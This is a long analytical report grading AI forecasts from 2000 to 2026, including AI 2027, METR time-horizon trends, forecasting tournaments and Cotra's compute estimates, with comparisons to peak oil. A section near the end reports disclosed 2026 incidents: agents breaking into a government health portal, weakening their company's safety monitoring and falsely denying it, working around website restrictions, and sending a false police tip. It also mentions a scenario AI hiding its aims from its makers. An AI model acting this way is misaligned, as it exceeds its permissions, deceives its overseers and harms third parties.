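Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later developed many of the main arguments for AI risk, expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably kill everyone. He also expected his small research group to build an AI more capable than people, probably by about 2010. Neither technology had been developed by then.

The nanotechnology forecast is one of the few forecasts of technological catastrophe whose date has passed. It failed at the first step because nobody built the technology, so the outcome is not evidence about what the technology would have done.

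In 2022 a critic used these forecasts to argue that people were giving Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk too much weight. By then Yudkowsky thought humanity was very unlikely to survive AI. The critic thought that at each stage of his career, Yudkowsky had been too confident in some dramatic belief about a coming technology. But the critic admitted that the examples were just the ones that came to mind, and quite possibly a biased sample. One AI researcher replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided making big claims.

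The researcher and the critic were partly arguing about different things. Someone can be among the first to notice a danger and still misjudge how likely it is. The researcher's reply is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but the critic was asking whether the risk was nearer 5 percent or 99 percent, and past overconfidence is relevant to that.

In a dispute with the researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at above 16 percent, while Christiano put it below 8 percent. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky was closer. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, credits him with forecasting the win, although he hadn't said that it would happen.

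In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that as a group they had been "just right" overall. But researchers surveyed in mid-2022 expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay, and chatbots could do it within months. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, found that participants in a forecasting tournament had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems.

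### A story about 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote an account of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026. He gave no probabilities, and he fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his story.

A story with that many details is bound to be wrong somewhere, so it is better to grade its claims separately. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. (The printed totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) Kokotajlo did better on the near future, getting seven of nine claims right for 2022 and seven of sixteen for 2024.

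Some of Kokotajlo's correct claims were surprisingly specific. He put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10^25 calculations, and he expected companies to earn enough by 2023 to recover their training costs within a year or so. But he wrongly expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024 and interest in chatbots to fade.

The reader graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. A stricter grader might have moved a few claims between groups, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

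Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the later years of the forecast with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had foreseen that chatbots would lead to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to agents that work on their own. He had called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. He wrongly expected companies to build these agents by training them on games such as Diplomacy, when they mostly used coding, maths and web research. He also underestimated how many people would be talking to chatbots.

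His social forecasts were much less accurate. In the story, AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate territories by 2026, and a Christian coalition builds its own email client, social network and payment system. None of this happened. The story also mentions "Harris' election" in 2024. Kokotajlo told Collier that his propaganda forecast was basically wrong, though he isn't sure how large the effect of propaganda has been, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results.

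### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was a more formal test. Participants gave probabilities on 172 questions and tried to persuade one another, with incentives for accuracy and for good arguments. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 38 questions that have resolved cover topics from nuclear weapons to renewable energy.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave one of these outcomes, the Olympiad gold medal, a 2.3 percent chance, and experts gave it 8.6 percent.

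A forecaster who gives an outcome a 10 percent chance isn't refuted when it happens. Four such AI outcomes happened, and if they had been independent, the chance of all four at 10 percent each would have been one in 10,000. They weren't independent, because a single burst of progress in AI could produce all of them, so the result is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Among the same people, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert put it at 3 percent. The experts forecast AI benchmark results more accurately, but this only weakly supports their higher estimate of extinction risk, because that risk also depends on whether people keep control of AI.

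### What worried forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey that is closer to the subject of AI risk, because its respondents were unusually worried about it. Most of the 421 respondents were recruited through AI Digest's social media posts and newsletter. Three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Around the start of 2025, they forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year.

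| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the level of a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
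| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were good at predicting benchmark scores. Their forecasts were too high on one benchmark, too low on two, and nearly exact on the others. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, including the one for weapons, which even this worried group had thought unlikely to rise. But the ratings describe what a model could help someone do, and respondents did not forecast whether anyone would do it.

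### "AI 2027" so far

The early part of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, contains many figures that can be checked. Its main events, in which AI takes over AI research and then becomes superintelligent, are set in 2027 and can't be checked yet. In a note added in November 2025, the team wrote that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

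In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measure's actual pace with its pace in the scenario. They concluded in February that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above their $18 billion forecast. But they had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, and it rose only to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the expected gain.

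By August their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It may have risen partly because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the poor one for SWE-bench. The estimate also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over individual forecasts instead of categories would have given 75 percent or more, but the team chose the less flattering figure.

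The most important measure for the scenario's main claim is how much AI speeds up AI research. In August, this speed-up was still well behind the scenario's schedule. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated in November that these figures put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent.

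A measure can't easily go from far behind schedule to five months ahead in three months unless something changed abruptly or the earlier estimates were poor. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The estimate also covers only one company. The estimate is a serious warning that the team's model was too slow, but it is weak evidence that the scenario is early or late by a particular number of months.

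The team's political forecasts for 2026 did worse. They expected China to bring its AI companies together in a national project by mid-year, but it had not. They also expected the leading American company to be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by then, but they doubt that any company is. They judge that their largest error was in forecasting how much public attention AI would get.

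### Was everyone too slow?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of progress. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and he later joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and Todd thinks someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

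The first six rows of the table below come from Todd's article. The last four are forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed because their dates were too early.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054 | OpenAI's AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |
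| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most of the panel | A time horizon of 3 hours, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
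| *AI 2027* team, April 2025 | Largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | AI better than radiologists within five years, so stop training them | The number of US radiologists grew by 17% from 2014 to 2023 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
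| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Missed, though it came true at Anthropic about a year late |

Todd's conclusion depends partly on which questions he chose. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the open maths problems all test reasoning on problems whose answers are easy to check, which is where AI has improved fastest. He leaves out SWE-bench Verified, where both *AI 2027* and the 421 survey respondents overestimated progress. His "almost everyone" is also too strong, because the survey respondents forecast FrontierMath almost exactly, months before Todd gave a lower figure for a year later.

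The 2054 forecast was a median, and a researcher who sees an even chance of something by 2054 can still allow a small chance of it by 2026. But by October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, so the forecast was a very large miss. Todd also underestimated AI, giving it a 7 percent chance of reaching that milestone by December 2027.

He is fairly open about results that don't suit his argument. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may also have been too optimistic. He notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

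AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias. It collects what it calls the loudest predictions, and by September 2026 it had marked four of the five settled ones as missed. People who run AI companies have reasons to promise a lot, so a list of their boldest statements will contain many dates that are too early. Some of the grades are also harsh. Amodei's prediction about AI-written code missed its date but later came true at his own company. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September.

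Hinton made a claim about what AI could do and gave advice based on the assumption that hospitals would need fewer radiologists. His forecast was graded in the ledger on the number of radiologists, which tests that assumption. An AI can outperform radiologists at reading scans without replacing them, since they also do other work.

Sceptics have made dated forecasts too. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is by a sceptic who had listed ten things that AI probably wouldn't do that year. One was to play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special help. By August the sceptic thought that forecast had already proved wrong, because Anthropic's Fable model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours in June.

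Todd is right about the direction of the error but overstates how general it was. The optimists' mistakes were also smaller. Amodei's forecast was about a year too early for Anthropic, while the researchers' median for the maths problem looks about 28 years too late.

AI forecasters have also moved their dates earlier, whereas Campbell had to keep moving his peak later. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that experts' median date for artificial general intelligence moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. Musk is an exception. The scorecard lists his current date as the end of 2026, a year after the one he missed.

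### Politics is harder to forecast

In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (December 2026), Nardo found that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's two scenarios had mostly held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly had not. ("Alpha" is an investor's word for an edge over the market.) People who took the trend lines seriously could forecast what AI would do, but there is no comparable trend for how Democrats will think about AI risk or whether America and China will negotiate.

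The pattern is real, though a little less consistent than Nardo suggests. Kokotajlo was wrong about chip factories, an industrial matter that Nardo doesn't list. He was right that America and China would fight over chip exports, though it happened two years earlier than in his story. Economic forecasts have also had mixed results. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue, but most correctly expected little effect on the wider economy. The clearest failures are forecasts about governments and public opinion.

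Two scenarios with the same lead writer are thin evidence on their own, but the survey of 421 forecasters shows the same pattern. The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but greatly overestimated public concern. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, seems to have made a similar mistake about China in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?*, a review of that essay's forecasts, wrote that Chinese spending on AI still looked tiny compared with American spending, and that China's government had even been holding up imports of advanced chips.

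This weakness matters for forecasts of catastrophe, because they depend on what governments, companies and the public do when AI becomes dangerous. Forecasters could underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster, as the peakists underestimated how people would respond to expensive oil. They could also expect more help from governments than will come. The worried forecasters who expected more public concern in 2025 than there was made the second kind of mistake.

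### Few forecasts of harm have come due

The forecasts of AI's consequences that can be scored are mostly about lesser harms. Kokotajlo's forecast of AI propaganda was too pessimistic, as far as anyone can tell. Most forecasters didn't predict mass unemployment by now, and any who did were wrong. The tournament and the survey collected forecasts of catastrophe from AI, but none of these has reached its date.

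The most relevant recent evidence comes from incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one June case, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported that the government didn't hear about it until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

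Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic published its own account that month, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

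These incidents are good evidence that current training doesn't reliably make agents respect limits, and that companies can take weeks or months to notice when agents exceed them. AI risk forecasters had long warned about both problems. If agents had become this capable and never exceeded their limits, that would have counted against the forecasters.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. An agent that gets round a restriction to finish its task differs from Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which hides its own long-term aims from its makers. The published cases don't establish that any agent had such aims, and the incidents did little damage. We also can't calculate how often such incidents happen from these cases, because nobody outside the companies knows how many times agents ran without trouble or how many incidents the companies missed.

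How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how likely they would be if AI turns out fine. Suppose a person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and is sure that incidents like these would come before one. If the person thinks they were also 80 percent likely if AI turns out fine, because early agents are clumsy, the estimate should rise only to about 12 percent. If the person thinks they were only 20 percent likely in that case, the estimate should rise to about 36 percent. Nobody has a good way to measure that likelihood, so reasonable people can draw quite different conclusions from the same reports.

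Most AI forecasters have so far expected capabilities to arrive later than they did, whereas peak oil forecasters repeatedly predicted a peak in production that failed to arrive on time. The AI record weakens the argument that the technology AI risk forecasters fear will always be decades away, but it can't show that they are right about what the technology will do.

Forecasts of catastrophe may take a long time to score, especially when the probabilities are low. Suppose someone trusts the tournament's superforecasters and experts equally, and humanity reaches 2100 without AI having destroyed it. The superforecasters gave this outcome a 99.62 percent chance and the experts 97 percent. After more than seventy years, that person should trust the superforecasters only slightly more, at about 51 percent to 49. If AI does destroy humanity, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Forecasters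 can be proved wrong quickly only if they give high probabilities and near dates, as many peakists did.

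## Extrapolated curves in AI forecasting, 2020 to 2026

Cavallo refitted Hubbert's data and found that an American URR of 600 billion barrels fit almost as well as 150 billion. AI forecasters also extend curves, and the best-known forecasts since 2020 have used three quite different methods. Whether they repeat Hubbert's mistake depends mostly on how far they extend the curve.

### Cotra's estimate of the computation required

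Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, treated the amount of computation as the main bottleneck, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to the method. The forecast date is the year when this equation first holds:

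S(t) · H(t) · A(t) = R

S is the amount a developer will spend on one training run, H is the number of calculations a dollar buys, and A is how much more efficient algorithms have become since 2020. R is the number of calculations training would have needed with 2020 algorithms.

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra could not measure R and estimated it from biology instead. A human brain performs very roughly 10^24 calculations by adulthood. Animal nervous systems performed perhaps 10^41 over the course of evolution. Cotra put about 65 percent of the weight between these extremes, on artificial networks that do about as much computation per second as a brain. The computation needed to train them depends on how long the system must work before it gets feedback on how well it did, which could be seconds or years. She kept 10 percent for the possibility that all her estimates were too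 low.

Cotra's median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. R is the main reason the range is so wide. If S, H and A each double every two and a half years, their product doubles every ten months, so a tenfold error in R moves the date by less than three years. Fast growth in demand likewise limited the effect of errors in Hubbert's URR on his American date. But the two biological extremes differ by a factor of 10^17, and the product would take 47 years to grow that much.

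R therefore resembles URR, because both are fixed totals that the forecaster has to supply from outside the data, and both largely determine the forecast date. Cotra handled R better than most peakists handled URR. She gave a wide range and included a term for better algorithms, while Campbell left future growth in known oil fields out of his estimates.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the blog Cold Takes, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. This use is more modest and safer than relying on the single date of 2052, but it still requires spending to keep growing and hardware to keep improving for decades.

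### How METR measures a time horizon

METR started from measurements of AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then ran AI systems on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the results become a time horizon. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to the chance of success, which can be written as:

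p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures give a b of about 0.81. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete about 17 percent of sixteen-hour tasks, and would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person half a minute or less. The half-minute figure may be too pessimistic. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the logistic curve tends to be too shallow, and reasonable alternatives can double the 80 percent horizon.

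AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that AI can do any two hours of an employee's work, because METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

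Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that, if the results carried over to real work, AI could do many software tasks that take people a month within five years. The doubling time has since shortened. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put it at about 3.6 months (110 days) by November 2026 and reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

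METR fits an exponential curve, which has no endpoint, to these horizons. On the data up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date). METR didn't fit an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. It explains that with only the left side of the S to go on, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). Cavallo found the same problem, and METR avoids it by using a curve with no ceiling.

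### The rate is firmer than the level

The horizons themselves are uncertain. METR's earlier set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that covered most of the progress in 2025. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

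The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

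*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated that horizons on a set of machine learning problems had doubled every 4.8 months, a rate similar to METR's, but it put Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. Even on METR's tasks, a doubling may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that human time tracks how hard a task is for AI fairly well, but that the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

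The larger doubt is whether the trend holds outside tasks with checkable answers. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

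Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about eighteen months. But Naam argues the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies.

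That would be a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's trend to predict when research will be automated. But the record covers only four months at one company, and an 80 percent threshold is hard to meet on real work. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no system can reach 80 percent at any length.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

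The AI Futures Project extrapolated METR's trend much further in its 2025 timelines model, which estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". One version extended the time horizon to the length the team thought such a system would need. Another started from a machine learning research benchmark and added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work.

In some of the model's simulated futures the doubling time was constant, and in others each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. Supporters of the second, "superexponential" curve argue that each increase in task length requires fewer new skills than the last, since someone who can run a project for a year can probably run one for two. They add that an AI able to do everything people do would have no finite horizon. These are reasonable arguments that growth might speed up at some point, but neither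 establishes the 10 percent figure or when the speed-up would begin.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked this part of the model hardest. A computational physicist who went through the roughly 300 lines of code, titotal found the case for the superexponential curve conceptually flawed and thought the supposedly exponential alternative wasn't really exponential. titotal also considered the more elaborate version worse than the simple one. The team released an updated model in June 2025, shortly before the critique appeared, and titotal judged that most of the objections still applied.

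The team had helped with the critique, and Lifland checked it for errors. The team replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" available, and that publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and let others find the faults. titotal mainly worried that people were basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". *The practical value of flawed models* takes a position in between. Its writer had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, but thought people could still sensibly act on a flawed model.

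Publishing the model worked as the team said it would, since an outsider found real problems within months. But the best available model can still be too poor to predict when anything will happen, and defending it as "least bad" doesn't answer that objection. Lifland apparently shared some of this concern, as he moved his own median to 2030, later than the model's December 2028, to allow for unknown mistakes.

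The superexponential line soon proved too high. One commenter on tdo's post noticed that the line reached four hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025, about ten times GPT-5's horizon in August of that year. The actual horizon passed three hours only in April 2026.

### Four revisions in a year

In December 2025 the team published a new model, and The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying his forecast was now "around 2030". In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Kokotajlo lowered his estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4, and of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

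The first change matters more. The new rate cuts the time needed for ten doublings, which take a two-hour horizon to roughly a work year, from 55 months to 40. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one saves only about six months at the new rate. But both figures assume that some finite horizon is enough. By August the team was listing this assumption among the method's "huge weaknesses", writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon, if any, corresponded to an Automated Coder.

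They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

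| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Date with a requirement of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downward | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months, so this method depends much less on a doubtful endpoint than the time horizon method. It depends more on how much AI helps programmers today, which programmers judge poorly.

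Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizon, uplift and revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three. The team acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them, though they tried not to look at the results first.

The November revision was the largest. Lifland and colleagues now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Simple extrapolations of different measures gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The team also filtered its existing model's simulated futures, keeping only those that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. The median date in those futures was February 2027. It moved later when the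 team also required a slower pace in May 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did more than anything else to change these forecasters' minds, but outsiders can't check most of it. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders also had trouble checking the expensive field database that peak oil forecasters used.

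### From a work week to a work month

Extending the latest figures is the easiest way to see the effect of the curve's shape. The extension starts from a horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026, the date of METR's update, and uses a doubling time of 3.6 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which also extrapolates METR's trend, counts a work month as 167 hours and a work year as 2,000.

Going from 40 hours to 167 takes 2.06 doublings. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, that takes 7.4 months, so the horizon reaches a month in early July 2027. If each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last, the first two take 3.6 and 3.24 months, and the remaining 0.06 of a doubling takes about five days. The total is then 7.0 months, which moves the date twelve days earlier, to late June.

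The table extends both curves further and adds a third, in which the doubling time returns at once to seven months.

| Horizon | Constant 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Back to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | July 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One work year | July 2028 | March 2028 | March 2030 |
| 100 work years | July 2030 | January 2029 | January 2034 |
| Infinite | Never | November 2029 | Never |

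The horizon in the third column becomes infinite because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, ten times the first doubling time, or 36 months here. That total doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A system that could manage only four-second tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day in November 2029 if its first doubling also took 3.6 months. When a forecaster uses this curve to predict a distant date, the result depends mostly on the forecaster's assumptions.

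Errors in the starting horizon affect the forecast date for the one-month task far more than the choice between the first two curves does. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by more than four months.

The past data don't settle which column is right. Doubling times have fallen from about 210 days to 110, but they could have shortened steadily, or the trend could have changed once, in about 2024, to a faster constant rate. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, attributed the faster trend to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). That increase would have to slow once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computing budgets, probably in 2026 or 2027, which is a reason to expect slower doubling again, as in the last column. Doubling on METR's tasks hadn't slowed by November.

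The oil data also fit more than one curve. One curve that put the American peak in 1964 and another that put it in 1982 would have given fairly similar production for 1962, just as the first two AI curves give nearly the same values for next summer.

### Which uses share Hubbert's weakness

To forecast that METR's horizon will double two or three more times, a forecaster has to assume that recent growth will continue for some months, but doesn't need to estimate a final level or what powerful AI requires. The forecast can still be wrong, but people find out quickly, whereas Hubbert's readers waited fourteen years for the American peak. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt had made the opposite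 correction, after a possible jump to eight hours failed to appear.

Forecasts of when AI will replace programmers or researchers are much closer to Hubbert's. They depend on a threshold that nobody has observed, such as Cotra's R, a required time horizon or a required uplift, and often on a guess about how the curve will bend before reaching it. The problem is most severe when a sceptic draws an S-curve through the same data and predicts a plateau, because the ceiling then comes almost entirely from the sceptic's assumptions.

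Frequent checking helps these longer forecasts less than it seems to. Each revision fits the model to the newest measurement, as Laherrère's extra bell curves did for oil, but that fit is no evidence about the distant part of the curve. A better test is to leave recent data out when fitting the model. *The Customer Is the Builder* does this by fitting the trend to older AI systems and comparing it with later ones, as Nehring did with oil basins, but warns that even this test can't validate the future path.

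METR may also run out of sufficiently long tasks before its measurements can show which curve is right. In November 2027, the constant curve gives a horizon of about 400 hours and the accelerating one about 580, a difference smaller than METR's usual margin of error. By May 2028, they give about 1,300 and 3,900 hours, a large enough difference to tell which is right. But METR would then need tasks that take a skilled person between eight months and two years, and someone would have to be timed doing them.

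## Limits, workarounds and adaptation in AI, 2022 to 2026

In the early 2020s, a popular reason to expect AI progress to level off was that developers would run out of text to train on. Developers found substitutes, as the oil industry had, so the people who predicted a stall repeated the peakists' mistake. AI risk forecasters have different weak points. Those who expect AI to improve itself very quickly may be assuming too much substitution, since clever software can't easily replace chips and electricity. Forecasts of catastrophe may underestimate how much people will adapt, although AI harm lacks the rising price that made people adapt to scarce oil.

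### How long the text would last

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers measure text in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the supply of public human-written text with the demand for it. Its 2024 revision estimated that the web pages in Google's index hold about 510 trillion tokens, and that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of them because much of the text is junk. Training on the same text several times has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. If developers use 20 percent and repetition multiplies that by four, 510 trillion tokens become about 400 trillion, which matches the paper's figure for the effective stock.

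The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the whole stock of 400 trillion tokens in ln(40)/ln(2.4), or about 4.2 years, which is 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also gave 2028 as the median year in which a single model would use the whole stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

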